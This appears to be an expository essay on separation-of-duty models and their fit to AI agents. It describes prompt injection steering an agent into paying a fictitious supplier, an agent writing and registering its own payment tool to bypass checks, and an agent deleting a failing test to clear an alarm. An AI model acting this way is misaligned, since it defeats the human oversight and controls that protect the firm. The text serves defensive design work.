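# Formal separation-of-duty models and how well they fit AI agents

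## Separation of duty and the three moments at which it can be checked

Separation of duty requires at least a stated number of different parties to complete a sensitive task. Businesses practised it long before computers, and the standard example is the purchase order. An employee who can both create and approve an order can approve one for goods that never existed and keep the money. If two people must act, the thief needs an accomplice, who may refuse or talk. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) says the rule discourages fraud by making it riskier to attempt. *The RSL99 Language for Role-Based Separation of Duty Constraints* (Ahn and Sandhu) includes serious mistakes as well as fraud, since a second person may also catch an honest error.

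Separation of duty came into computer security in the 1970s. As Simon and Zurko recount, Roger Needham observed in 1973 that a lock with two keys is sturdier than a lock with one, because no single accident or deception opens it. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included the idea in their eight design principles as "separation of privilege". In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson made separation of duty one of the two controls in their model of commercial integrity. Several more formal models followed, which mostly agree on the rule's purpose but differ on when a computer should apply it: when somebody hands out rights, when a person takes up a role, or when a particular action is about to happen.

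### Purchase order PO-17

Clark and Wilson explained their model with a purchase, and a version of it will do for agents too. A firm handles purchase order PO-17 in four steps:

1. authorise the order;
2. record the delivery;
3. record the invoice;
4. authorise the payment.

The order has to come first and the payment last. The delivery and the invoice can come in either sequence. Three employees, Ana, Ben and Chen, share these four steps, so one of them will have to take two.

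Separation of duty requires $|D| \ge k$ before PO-17 can be paid, where $D$ is the set of different parties who carry out steps on the order and $k$ is at least 2. Meeting this count doesn't guarantee that fraud takes more than one dishonest person. Suppose Ana authorises an order to a fictitious supplier, records a delivery that never happened and records a forged invoice, and Ben authorises the payment. Two parties have acted, but Ana needed no accomplice, because Ben saw three documents that agreed with one another and paid in good faith. If Ben had been recording deliveries, Ana would have had to persuade him to lie, since no goods came. The steps must be divided so that somebody else has an independent view of the facts. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, add that organisations make collusion less likely by giving the separate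 steps to people with different skills or divergent interests.

Real rule books can be imprecise on this point. Under the University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual*, no employee may have authority to issue a purchase order, match the evidence of delivery, match the vendor's invoice and authorise payment. These are almost exactly the steps of PO-17. Read literally, the rule forbids only the combination of all four, so Ana, with her three steps, would comply.

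Suppose each of the three employees now has an agent, a program in which a language model chooses and makes tool calls to carry out a task. A tool call is one request to read data or change something in an outside system, here the firm's purchasing software. Ana might tell her agent to "clear the backlog of orders" and let it choose which tool calls to make.

Suppose Ana's agent holds the rights to all four steps. An outsider sends her a message containing text that steers the model towards a supplier that doesn't exist. The agent authorises PO-17, records a delivery, records the invoice attached to the message and authorises the payment. All four tool calls are within its rights, the firm's records agree with one another, and nobody inside the firm meant to steal anything.

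An agent can easily come to hold that many rights. In security guidance from July 2026, Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. The team then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants it wider access than intended without rethinking the role. This is a vendor's account, with no figures to show how common the pattern is, but the mechanism is plausible.

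### The reference monitor

To enforce a separation-of-duty rule, some component has to refuse requests that break it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (James P. Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, introduced the standard idea of such a component, the reference monitor. Every access must pass through the reference monitor, the programs it controls must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test.

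*Security Policies*, a survey by Anderson, Stajano and Lee, formalizes a policy as a function $allow(s, o, a)$, which takes a subject, an object and an action and returns yes or no. In the survey's military example, the function compares two labels. If a process labelled "Secret" tries to read a "Top Secret" file, the function returns no, regardless of what happened earlier.

Separation of duty usually also requires knowing what has already happened. Whether Ana may authorise the payment on PO-17 depends on whether she authorised the order, and neither her label nor the file's label records this. The function therefore needs a fourth argument and becomes $allow(s, o, a, h)$, where $h$ is a record of what has happened so far. The fourth argument is unnecessary if rights are assigned in advance so that nobody can authorise both orders and payments. Much of the difference between the formal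 models is in whether they do this.

The natural place for an agent's reference monitor is the harness, the software that carries tool calls from the model to outside systems. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, puts the checks in both the harness and the network, since controlling tool calls achieves little if the agent can open its own internet connection. It keeps the checks out of the prompt because an instruction such as "never approve your own orders" may influence what a model does, but text in the data it reads can too, as the message in Ana's inbox did.

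### What a check can use at each moment

Role-based access control supplies most of the vocabulary for the timing question. In the NIST proposal (NIST is the US standards institute), a permission is an approval to perform an operation on one or more protected objects. A role is a job function, and for the purposes of a computer it works as a named set of permissions that administrators assign to users. A session is a period of activity that belongs to one user, who activates some of the assigned roles in it. If $u$ is the user of session $s$, then

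$$active(s) \subseteq assigned(u)$$

and the permissions available in the session are those of the active roles, added together. Ana may have both a purchasing role and a payments role and spend the morning with only the first one active.

Simon and Zurko sort constraints on roles into three kinds, each checked at a different moment: constraints on who may be a member of a role, on when a member may activate it, and on what a member may do with it once it is active.

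Entitlement time is the moment when an administrator assigns rights or roles, before any work begins. The check can use one list of who has which role and another of which permissions each role contains. It can refuse to give Ana the payments role because she already has the purchasing role, even if PO-17 does not exist yet. If it refuses, no later sequence of events under those assignments lets her do both jobs. The check runs only when assignments change and needs no record of past orders, but it has to cover both lists. Ahn and Sandhu point out that if a firm defines conflicts only between roles, an administrator can put two conflicting permissions into a single role, by mistake or on purpose, without breaking the rule.

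Activation time is when a session takes up some of the roles already assigned to its user. The check can now also use the set of active roles, and it may limit how many users are in a role at once. Simon and Zurko give a limit of two as an example. While Ana's purchasing role is active, the check can block her from activating the payments role. But it still has no order number, so it cannot distinguish Ana paying for her own order from Ana paying for Ben's.

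At action time, a principal attempts a particular operation on a particular object, and the check can use the operation, the object and the record of earlier actions. Simon and Zurko describe the record as a three-dimensional matrix of bits indexed by principal, action and target. A bit is 1 if that principal has performed that action on that target. For PO-17, three employees, four actions and one order give twelve bits. When Ana asks to authorise the payment, the reference monitor looks up the bit for (Ana, authorise the order, PO-17). If the bit is 1, it denies the request. If Ben authorised the order, Ana's bit is 0 and she may go ahead. Ana can therefore get different answers for two orders in the same minute, even with the same active roles.

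That precision requires a record that contains every relevant action, including those that reached the purchasing system by some other route, and attributes each action to the right party. An entitlement-time check doesn't need a complete record of actions, but it does need correct attribution.

Writers often group activation time and action time as "dynamic" or "run-time" separation, in contrast to "static" separation at entitlement time. The word "dynamic" has caused some confusion because Simon and Zurko use it for a family of policies that includes checks against history, while Ferraiolo and colleagues use it only for limits on which roles may be active together. The second meaning is safer to use, because a product that offers "dynamic separation of duty" in that sense may hold no record of who did what to PO-17.

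### Users, principals and subjects

All of these checks compare parties, so they depend on what counts as a party. Sandhu (1992), in *A Lattice Interpretation of the Chinese Wall Policy*, distinguished three concepts that earlier work had conflated. A user is a human being. A principal is one of the identities under which a user works. A subject is a running program that acts for one principal. His example is Jane Doe, a single user who works on two projects, Red and Blue. She has three principals: JDoe for her personal files, and JDoe.Red and JDoe.Blue for the projects. When she logs in as JDoe.Red and opens a text editor, the editor is a subject with the access rights of JDoe.Red and no access to the files of project Blue.

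A user can have many principals and a principal many subjects, but each subject belongs to one principal and each principal to one user. Every running program can therefore be traced to exactly one person, provided that nobody has two user identities. Sandhu calls this assumption a prerequisite for separation of duty.

He drew the distinction because people and programs call for different kinds of trust. No computer can stop a dishonest consultant from leaking a client's secrets by telephone. But if a program with hidden malicious code could leak the same secrets without its user's knowledge, a computer can prevent that by limiting the program more tightly than the user. Ana's agent is in much the same position as that program, since her honesty did not protect the firm once the text in her inbox had steered the model.

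In Sandhu's scheme, an agent is a subject because it is a running program. But agents fit the scheme less easily than the text editor does, in a few ways.

The first is identity. Microsoft reports that teams often fail to settle whether an agent acts under its own identity, under rights delegated by a user, or under a mix of the two. Teams tend to discover the gap during an incident, when the logs contain the tool call but not the authority behind it. If Ana's agent runs as one of her principals, the link to her is intact. If it has its own identity, it is a principal without a user, which Sandhu's definitions do not allow. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity and a named human owner, which more or less restores the missing link. Ferraiolo and colleagues noticed the difficulty early. They remark that the concept of a user could be extended to "intelligent autonomous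 agents", but limit it to human beings for simplicity.

Agents also start other agents. In Silverlock's description, an agent can invoke a tool that invokes another agent, which then calls an outside system on behalf of the original person, and that person's identity can be lost along the way. Suppose Ana's agent starts one helper to record the delivery and another to record the invoice. The purchasing system receives requests from three programs, but by Sandhu's definitions all three are subjects of one user, so $|D|$ is still 1.

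An agent may work for several people at once. If Ana and Ben share one in a team channel, it has two parents. Sandhu mentions this in a footnote as the most general case, in which a subject obtains some privileges from each of several parents, but sets it aside for simplicity. This would be awkward for PO-17 because the agent could take the right to authorise the order from Ana and the right to authorise the payment from Ben, and a record that listed the two grantors would make it look as if two people had done the work.

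The rule is based on the number of users involved, but the reference monitor receives requests from subjects. Simon and Zurko noted the same gap between users and principals. They wanted systems to be able to group all of a user's principals, so that duties are separated between people and not just between login names. For agents, the group must also include every program that a person's instruction starts, directly or indirectly.

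### Why the moment matters more for agents

A conventional payment program takes the same steps in the same order each time, and someone can read the code before it runs. A clerk has more freedom but works slowly enough for colleagues to notice what is happening. An agent's actions are not fixed in advance, because the model chooses each tool call based on what the previous one returned. According to Microsoft, no single human explicitly approves each step.

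This weakens any check that relies on somebody foreseeing the sequence. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk to its reviewer, but together they allow chains of actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Because a reviewer at entitlement time can't predict what the agent will do, the review can only assess what the agent could do with all its permissions, used in any order.

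An agent's speed weakens checks made after it acts. The Georgia manual backs up its rule with periodic supervisory review of the payment journals, which is sensible when a fraud takes a clerk several days. Ana's agent could finish all four steps on PO-17 well before the next review. Silverlock makes a similar argument about monitoring systems tuned to human activity, which may react only after the data is gone, and concludes that the control must apply at the point of action. In his model, each action needs its own permission, which depends on who the agent is, what task it has and which sensitive resources the run has already touched.

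Separation of duty is also worth checking before action time. Silverlock himself puts at least as much weight on reducing the agent's rights at the start of a task, which leaves less to judge later. An agent that never holds the right to authorise payments cannot pay for PO-17, whatever it reads and in whatever order it works. Once it holds that right, the firm depends on a complete record and a correct answer at the moment of the call.

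## The Clark-Wilson model: certified procedures and access triples

Clark and Wilson's model relies on separation of duty and on the well-formed transaction, in which users can change important data only through programs that keep it consistent, much as double-entry bookkeeping requires a clerk who credits one account to debit another. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) that security research had concentrated on military secrecy, while businesses cared more about whether their records were right. Katzke and Ruthberg reprinted the paper in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (1989), along with the findings of a workshop that had met to test the model.

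### The nine rules

In the Clark-Wilson model, constrained data items are those whose integrity the firm wants to protect, such as the order, delivery, invoice and payment records of PO-17. All other data items are unconstrained, including a supplier's invoice that has just arrived by email. A transformation procedure (TP) is a program that changes constrained items from one valid state to another. An integrity verification procedure (IVP) checks that constrained items are in a valid state, as an accountant does when balancing the books.

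People apply the C rules by certifying programs and lists before anyone relies on them. The system enforces the E rules while it runs.

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| C1 | Each IVP correctly establishes whether the constrained items are valid at the time it runs. |
| C2 | Each TP takes valid data to valid data, for a stated list of constrained items. |
| C3 | The list of triples in E2 meets the separation-of-duty requirement. |
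| C4 | Each TP writes enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct the operation. |
| C5 | A TP that takes unconstrained data either makes a valid change or makes none, for every possible value of that data. |
| E1 | Only TPs can change constrained items, and only the items on their certified lists. |
| E2 | A TP runs only if a triple permits that user to run it on those items. |
| E3 | The system authenticates every user who tries to run a TP. |
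| E4 | Only someone entitled to certify a TP may change its lists, and that person may not run it. |

Clark and Wilson use "certify" loosely. At the workshop, they explained that they would accept any method suitable in the context for assuring that a TP works correctly. Their follow-up paper, published in Ruthberg and Polk (1989), *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity*, divides certification into two tasks. The certifier has to show that the program meets its specification, which includes showing that the running code corresponds to the source code, and that the specification matches the real process. A program that calculates depreciation can meet its specification and still be wrong if the specification has the wrong formula.

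### Why the data should stay valid

The rules support an argument by induction. Let $V$ be the set of valid states of the constrained data and $s_0$ the system's initial state. Let $T(s, x)$ be the state after procedure $T$ runs in state $s$ with unconstrained input $x$.

1. An IVP that satisfies C1 establishes that $s_0 \in V$.
2. By C2 and C5, if $s \in V$ then $T(s, x) \in V$, for every certified $T$ and every $x$. If $T$ rejects the input, the state stays as it was, which is also valid.
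3. By E1, nothing except a certified TP changes the data, so each state $s_{n+1}$ equals $T(s_n, x_n)$ for some $T$ and $x_n$.

It follows that $s_n \in V$ for every $n$, however many procedures have run and in whatever sequence.

A new system starts in a valid state because an empty database contains no corrupt data. Clark and Wilson noted this but still wanted regular integrity verification procedures (IVPs), much as a firm with good daily controls still balances its books at the end of the year. When a commenter objected that the IVP is necessary only if one distrusts the rest of the method, Clark and Wilson agreed that this was true in practice.

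Katzke and Ruthberg record that the workshop's group on assurance doubted the induction was sound for anything beyond "toy systems". The group's hardest question was whether a group of well-formed transactions is itself well formed. For example, the purchase in PO-17 is half finished after Ben records the delivery and before anyone records the invoice. If $V$ excludes that state, the delivery procedure breaks C2, but if $V$ includes it, every other procedure must handle half-finished purchases.

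A more basic limit is that $V$ describes only the firm's records. Every state in Ana's fraud with the fictitious supplier may be valid. To keep the records in line with the outside world, Clark and Wilson relied on separation of duty and on an IVP that includes manual work, such as counting the boxes in the storeroom.

### PO-17 as a table of triples

An access triple binds a user, a TP and a set of constrained items. Here is one possible set for PO-17:

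| User | TP | Constrained items |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | AuthoriseOrder | PO-17 order |
| Ben | RecordDelivery | PO-17 order and delivery |
| Chen | RecordInvoice | PO-17 order and invoice |
| Chen | AuthorisePayment | PO-17 order, delivery, invoice and payment |

Giving Chen two steps is defensible if AuthorisePayment blocks payment for more than Ana ordered or Ben received, because Chen then can't turn a false invoice into money alone. Under C3, a person has to judge whether this is good enough. Clark and Wilson did not expect a computer to work out whether two employees have conflicting motives or are colluding.

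Suppose the message in Ana's inbox steers her agent into calling AuthorisePayment on PO-17. The system authenticates the request as Ana's, as E3 requires. It then looks for a triple that contains Ana, AuthorisePayment and the PO-17 records, finds none, and refuses the call before AuthorisePayment starts. This check doesn't depend on why the agent made the call or who authorised the order.

This check runs at action time, but it only looks up a decision made at entitlement time, when somebody certified the table. That makes it coarser than a check against history. If the firm writes its triples to cover all purchase orders, Ana can't pay for Ben's orders either. The firm could write separate triples for each order, so that Ana can pay for PO-18 and not for PO-17, but then somebody has to certify a new set of triples with every purchase.

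The workshop's auditing group wanted to delete C3, arguing that it was only an example of E2. That seems mistaken, because a table that gives Ana all four triples satisfies E1, E2 and E3 but violates C3.

The table also leaves out the order of the steps. If Chen calls AuthorisePayment before the goods arrive, E2 permits the call because the triple exists. Only a test inside AuthorisePayment can stop the payment, so an important rule ends up in program code, where someone reviewing the triples won't see it. Clark and Wilson themselves complained that the systems of their day did not make sequences of TPs explicit. They wrote that a system that checked separation directly would need to know these sequences, probably from a list that a person supplied.

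Clark and Wilson write in their follow-up paper, in Ruthberg and Polk, that the system would also need a way to encode which steps require different people and a record of each sequence in progress. They marked this feature as optional in their proposed rating scheme because they did not know how to build it into an operating system. Later models check the order of steps against a record.

### An agent that calls certified tools

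A firm can put an AI agent in the user's place in the Clark-Wilson model. The agent's tools are the TPs, and whatever the language model writes into a tool call (an order number, an amount, a supplier's name) is unconstrained data. Rule C5 already requires each tool to handle any value, including nonsensical or malicious ones. The induction doesn't depend on the caller's judgement, so if the rules hold, a confused or manipulated language model can't make the constrained data invalid.

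The agent can still make bad use of calls that the table permits. With Ana's triple, it can order 400 chairs that nobody needs from a genuine supplier. AuthoriseOrder can cap the amount and require an approved supplier, but it can't check whether the firm wants the chairs, because the firm's records don't show that.

E3 needs more care with agents than with employees. Clark and Wilson thought passwords too weak for separation of duty, because someone who has another user's password can act in the system as two people. They wanted a physical token, which is harder to lend. An agent with Ana's, Ben's and Chen's credentials can carry out all four steps on PO-17 and satisfy E2 every time. Whoever certifies the triples under C3 therefore has to know which credentials each agent can use, as well as which employee is named in each row.

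### An agent as the procedure itself

Suppose the firm replaces RecordInvoice with an agent that reads each emailed invoice and writes directly to the invoice record. The agent is now a TP, so C2 and C5 apply to the model. The certifier must show that for every possible email, including one that contains an instruction to ignore the order and enter a larger amount, the agent either writes a valid record or writes nothing.

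Nobody can certify this for a language model. Testing covers only a sample of emails, and an attacker can choose from the rest. Reading the program doesn't help much either, because the model's behaviour comes from numerical weights learned in training, which a reviewer can't compare with a specification line by line.

A low error rate does not rescue the induction. Suppose the agent writes an invalid record once in every 1,000 invoices, at random. The probability that it has written no invalid record after 1,000 invoices is

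$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

and it keeps falling, whereas the induction needs it to stay at 1. An attacker who looks for the bad inputs will do worse damage than the random rate suggests. Since Clark and Wilson allowed many methods of certification, a firm might decide that heavy testing is enough for records of little value. That could be a sensible business decision, but the firm would then depend on an IVP to find the errors before it pays, and it would have given up the guarantee in C5.

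In his paper in Ruthberg and Polk, Robert Jueneman described a similar problem, which he called the "Sorcerer's Apprentice". A program may be trusted to do exactly what it is told and still be unable to reject inputs that it should never act on. His example is targeting software for a tactical missile, which cannot simply reject coordinates inside its own country because the army might need them during an invasion. His remedy is to let such a program read only trusted data. This would not work for the invoice agent, whose job is to read what outsiders send.

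A better repair is to split the job between the model and a small conventional program. The model reads the email and proposes a supplier, an order number and an amount. The program, which is the TP, checks the proposal against the order and writes the record, so the model is again only a caller. Some errors will still get through. If Ana ordered goods for \$1,000 and the supplier invoiced \$900, a model that misreads the amount as \$1,000 produces a proposal that matches the order, and the program writes an incorrect record that passes every internal test.

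### An agent that writes its own code

The principle behind E4, which Clark and Wilson described as the most basic rule of separation, is that the person who can create a TP must not be able to run it. Bringing a new TP into use should therefore take two people. Coding agents, however, routinely write a program and run it themselves a moment later.

An agent's script is often harmless. If it only calls the certified tools, each call still has to pass E2, so the script is just another caller. If it tries to open the purchasing database directly, E1 blocks it because nobody has certified the script for those records.

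An agent violates E4 if it can also change the lists. Suppose Ana's agent writes a procedure called QuickPay, which authorises a payment without checking for a delivery. The agent has write access to the tool configuration, so it registers QuickPay as a TP and adds a triple that lets Ana run it on the PO-17 records. On the next call, the procedure is listed, the triple matches and the user is genuine, so E1, E2 and E3 all pass. These checks give no protection, because the same party wrote, certified and used the procedure.

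The auditing group at the 1987 workshop proposed initially treating a new TP as an unconstrained data item, which a special procedure can later promote to production under a division of duties. A script from an agent would then be untrusted input, like an invoice from a stranger. No promotion procedure can determine correctness for every possible program (a well-known result in the theory of computation), but C5 permits the procedure to reject any program it can't verify.

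In practice, an agent may write several scripts during one task, and a person who has to approve them all will either hold up the work or stop reading closely. Having another of Ana's agents promote the scripts doesn't help, because both agents are Ana's. A firm can avoid most of the problem by running generated code in a sandbox with no access to constrained items. The output is treated as unconstrained data, so it passes through a certified tool like any other input. The firm then needs E4's strict separation only for the few scripts it wants to keep as tools.

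### Designs in which a model proposes and a validator commits

*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) uses much the same arrangement for agents. It treats everything a model generates as a proposal without authority. A deterministic gate checks each proposal against the current state and a set of executable constraints, $\mathcal{C}$. If the proposal passes, the gate appends it to a log, which is the only source of committed data. Otherwise, the gate records a reason for the rejection. In the paper's running example, a father's flight is delayed and a model reschedules the family's Thanksgiving. The new plan is well formed but silently drops the trip to collect Grandma. The gate rejects it because a plan may not delete a commitment already in the log.

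Their central theorem closely resembles the 1987 induction. If models can only make proposals, only the gate can extend the log, and the gate accepts only what $\mathcal{C}$ permits, then the committed data are correct relative to $\mathcal{C}$, no matter how wrong or deceptive the model's proposals are.

They also add a protection for repairs that Clark and Wilson did not have. The easiest way for an agent to clear an alarm may be to delete the evidence, for instance by removing a failing test. The gate therefore admits a repair only if it can verify that the fault is gone or if the evidence remains available. On PO-17, an agent couldn't resolve a mismatch between invoice and delivery by deleting the report of it.

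In one benchmark, Chang and Geng compared the gate with two deliberately permissive baselines that let proposers commit their own changes. Both baselines committed 35 invalid changes. The gate committed none and still admitted the five valid ones. In two small pilots, four language models submitted 80 proposals, and the gate again committed no invalid changes. Of the 40 proposals the models made while a plan was under way, the gate admitted 24 and rejected 16. The extra checking reduced throughput by 5.2 to 6.6 per cent.

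These results are good evidence that the software does what it should and that the gate does not reject everything. They are weaker evidence of safety, since "invalid" means invalid under $\mathcal{C}$, and a gate without bugs scores zero on that measure by construction. The theorem also assumes that code can write to the log only through the gate. Chang and Geng have regression tests for parts of that boundary but no machine-checked proof, and they acknowledge that the gate will miss any hazard that $\mathcal{C}$ omits.

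The gap is larger for separation of duty, because the gate accepts or rejects a proposal based only on its contents, regardless of who made it. This helps against unreliable models, but it removes the user from the triple. If a payment on PO-17 is valid when Chen proposes it, it is also valid when Ana does. Mnemosyne therefore provides the well-formed transaction, but separation of duty, the other half of the Clark-Wilson model, has to be enforced by a check before the gate.

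*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) draws on Clark and Wilson for a design in which the agent has no authority to carry out certain high-risk actions. The agent declares what it intends to do, and a central hub replies with a random identifier and a list of facts it needs confirmed. The agent then collects a signed statement of each fact from a separate service. The hub checks that the signatures are genuine, that the statements carry the right identifier and haven't expired, and that none is missing. It then applies a fixed policy and either performs the action or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so.

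His main example is an agent releasing new software. The policy requires passing tests with at least 80 per cent coverage, two approvals from code reviewers, no unresolved comments and no serious known vulnerabilities. For PO-17, the warehouse system could sign a statement that the goods had arrived. The agent would carry the statement to the hub but could not forge it, because it doesn't have the warehouse's key. This addresses the weakness in the induction, since at least some of the evidence comes from outside the records that the agent can change.

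The value of this design depends on the services. As Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges, the hub verifies that a service signed a statement, not that the statement is true. If Ana's agent can enter deliveries in the warehouse system, that system will sign a record of a delivery that never happened. The release policy receives only the number of approvals, so the code-review service must make sure that the two approvers are different people and that neither is the person behind the agent. Someone still has to do the certification that C3 requires. The design also does not stop an agent that reaches a harmful goal through a series of individually legitimate actions. Salfeld-Nebgen offers a proof-of-concept implementation and worked examples but no measurements, so the design's overhead and error rate in real use are unknown.

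### Whether certification only moves the difficulty

A sceptic can object that certification is still hard. Nobody could certify the model, so the designers rely on certifying the tools and the constraint set instead, which is also hard. Chang and Geng more or less concede this. They call their main theorem deliberately simple once one trusts the gate, and they leave constructing a faithful $\mathcal{C}$ to whoever builds the application. Participants at the 1987 workshop had the same worry about ordinary software. When the assurance group asked for full-scale demonstrations, an audience member replied that 747s fly without formal verification. Someone answered that the 747 had gone through assurance steps very similar in concept, and probably wouldn't fly without them.

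AuthorisePayment is much easier to certify than the model, although the sceptic is right that the difficulty moves there. It can be a short program that takes an order number and compares a few records, so people can read it, test its boundary cases and perhaps prove some of its properties. Its certification remains valid when the firm replaces the model, which may happen several times a year, and covers every agent that calls the tool. A certificate for the model, even if one were possible, would lapse with each new version.

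This reply only works for narrow tools. Many agents have a command line, a web browser or a tool that runs any database query. Such a tool has no specific transformation to certify, and giving it access to constrained items makes the AI model act as the TP again. A firm that wants the benefits of the Clark-Wilson model has to keep general tools away from the constrained items and build narrow ones, which costs money and makes the agent less flexible.

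Narrow tools also raise the assurance group's question about combinations again. The workshop's group on granularity wanted TPs small enough that each one conveys little authority. But splitting a task into smaller procedures creates more possible sequences, and an agent is likely to try some no clerk would have thought of. C2 still guarantees that each step ends in a valid state. The triples, and how well somebody judged them under C3, determine whether an agent can carry out a whole sequence that the firm would not have allowed a single person to complete.

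## Static separation of duty: excluding role assignments, and the cost of verifying them

In the Clark-Wilson model, a person reads the table of triples and judges whether it separates duties well enough. Static separation of duty automates part of this check. An administrator declares certain roles mutually exclusive, and the system refuses any assignment that would give one user too many of them.

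### The rule in INCITS 359

INCITS 359 is the American standard for role-based access control. NIST's archived project page, *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, dates its adoption to February 2004 and its revision to 2012. The current edition is INCITS's *Information technology* (2012), designated INCITS 359-2012 (R2022). The suffix marks a reaffirmation of the 2012 edition, according to ANSI's *Role Based Access Control (RBAC), INCITS 359*. The formal rule below follows ANSI's *Role Based Access Control* (2003), the public draft that preceded adoption. Static separation is optional in that draft, so a product can conform to the standard without offering it.

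An exclusion is a pair $(R, n)$, where $R$ is a set of roles and $n$ is a whole number from 2 up to the size of $R$. No user may have $n$ or more of the roles in $R$:

$$|assigned(u) \cap R| < n \quad \text{for every user } u$$

Earlier models mostly excluded roles in pairs. Ferraiolo and colleagues found this too restrictive and gave the example of a firm where no one may hold three of the four purchasing roles, so $|R| = 4$ and $n = 3$.

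The choice of $n$ gives only coarse control over how many people an order needs. Suppose each of the four steps on PO-17 has its own role. With $n = 3$, an employee may have two roles, so two employees can finish the order. With $n = 2$, each employee may have only one role, so the order needs four people. In general, $m$ single-step roles need at least $\lceil m/(n-1) \rceil$ people, so a firm that wants a minimum of exactly three can't get it from one rule over all four roles.

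Role hierarchies need a stricter version of the rule. A senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it, so a user can gain a role without anyone assigning it directly. If $r' \succeq r$ means that $r'$ is the same as $r$ or senior to it, then

$$authorised(u) = \{\, r : r' \succeq r \text{ for some } r' \in assigned(u) \,\}$$

and the rule becomes $|authorised(u) \cap R| < n$. In an example from Ferraiolo and colleagues, an Accounts Receivable Supervisor inherits the role of Accounts Receivable Clerk. If the clerk's role excludes Billing Clerk, the supervisor's role does too.

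No usable role can therefore sit above two roles that exclude each other. Kuhn concluded in *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* that a system with any exclusions can't have a "root" role that contains every other role. If a team wants to give an agent an administrator role to save time, either the exclusions block it, or the role works outside the hierarchy and the exclusions don't apply to that agent.

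### The policy and the mechanism

Exclusions are a means to an end, and the end is that too few people can't complete the task. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, define the two separately. Let $P$ be the set of permissions that a task needs. Their static separation-of-duty policy requires that no $k-1$ users have all of $P$ between them:

$$perms(u_1) \cup \dots \cup perms(u_{k-1}) \not\supseteq P \quad \text{for all } u_1, \dots, u_{k-1}$$

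If this holds and nobody's rights change while PO-17 is open, at least $k$ parties must act on it. Kuhn had earlier stated the same condition for $k = 2$, where no user may have every permission in $P$.

The policy concerns permissions and groups of users, whereas an exclusion concerns roles and one user at a time. The standard calls its exclusions "static separation of duty", and Li and colleagues think this name invites two mistakes. A firm may declare exclusions without writing down what they are meant to achieve. Or it may choose exclusions that achieve their purpose at first but no longer do so after somebody changes what the roles permit.

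The policy is fairly blunt, since it specifies how many people are required but not their qualifications. Ninghui Li and Qihua Wang later designed an algebra for policies that can specify both, such as requiring two different people, one of whom is an accountant.

### A table in which every exclusion holds and the policy fails

This table adapts an example from Li and colleagues to PO-17. Two roles permit the same step, which often happens when more than one department can place orders.

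| Role | Step it permits | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | authorise the order | Chen |
| Quality | authorise the order | Ben |
| Warehouse | record the delivery | Ana |
| Accounting | record the invoice | Ben |
| Finance | authorise the payment | Ana |

The firm wants at least three people to carry out the four steps, and it wants nobody to be able to both order and pay. It declares two exclusions, Engineering with Finance and Quality with Finance, and both hold. Ana has Finance but neither of the ordering roles, so nobody can both order and pay. But Ben can authorise the order and record the invoice, and Ana can record the delivery and authorise the payment, so two people can complete the task and the three-person policy fails.

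Adding one more exclusion, $R$ = {Warehouse, Accounting, Finance} with $n = 2$, fixes this. Those three roles must now go to three different people, so Ana has to give up either Warehouse or Finance. Each of the three is the only role that permits its step.

The repair also forbids acceptable arrangements. In the earlier table of triples, Ana authorised the order, Ben recorded the delivery, and Chen recorded the invoice and authorised the payment. No two of them could complete PO-17, so that arrangement satisfies the three-person policy. The new exclusion rejects it because Chen would need both Accounting and Finance. Li and colleagues show that exclusions can match a role-level policy precisely only in two special cases. In all other cases, a firm has to accept exclusions somewhat stricter than it needs.

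Kuhn describes a way around even the simplest exclusion policy. Suppose roles P and Q exclude each other, and Q contains the permissions b and c. Role R also contains b, and role S also contains c. A user with P, R and S then has both permissions that the exclusion should have kept from a user of P, without having Q.

Kuhn's remedy is "complete exclusion", under which no other role may contain any permission of a mutually exclusive role. He proves that this suffices for $k = 2$ when the exclusion applies at entitlement time and the task's permissions are split between mutually exclusive roles. This is because a user with every permission would need all of those roles, as no other role contains the permissions, and the exclusion prevents any user from holding them all. The weaker condition that each of two exclusive roles has some permission the other lacks is necessary but not sufficient.

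### How hard the checks are

Li and colleagues asked how much computing it takes to answer four questions.

| Question | Difficulty in general | Changes that call for a new check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the present assignment meet the policy? | coNP-complete | A user gains a role, or a role gains a permission or inherits another role |
| Does the present assignment satisfy the exclusions? | Efficient | A user gains a role, a role inherits another, or an exclusion becomes stricter |
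| Do the exclusions guarantee the policy under every possible assignment? | coNP-complete | A role gains a permission from the policy or inherits another role, or an exclusion becomes weaker |
| Could any set of exclusions guarantee the policy? | coNP-complete | A role gains a permission from the policy, or the hierarchy changes |

A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. If an assignment breaks the policy, the evidence is a list of $k-1$ users who together have all the permissions. Such a list is easy to check but may be hard to find. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves any of them quickly on every input.

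Li and colleagues prove that checking the policy directly is hard by using set covering, a standard hard problem. Given a collection of sets and a number $B$, the task is to find $B$ of the sets that together contain every element. They turn each element into a permission and each set into a user who holds the permissions for its elements, and let $k = B + 1$. Some group of $k-1$ users then breaks the policy exactly when $B$ sets cover every element, so a fast method for checking every policy would also solve set covering quickly.

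Verification is still hard when the system checks only the latest change. In the 2004 conference version of *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Bizri and Tripunitara consider a user who has just gained a role. The system must check whether $k-2$ other users together have the permissions this user still lacks, which is the same kind of problem with slightly smaller numbers.

To check the exclusions, a program counts how many of the listed roles each user has for each exclusion, and compares the count with $n$. The work grows in proportion to the number of users times roles times exclusions. When a user gains a role, the program has to recount only that user's roles. This check takes much less computation because it never looks at combinations of users.

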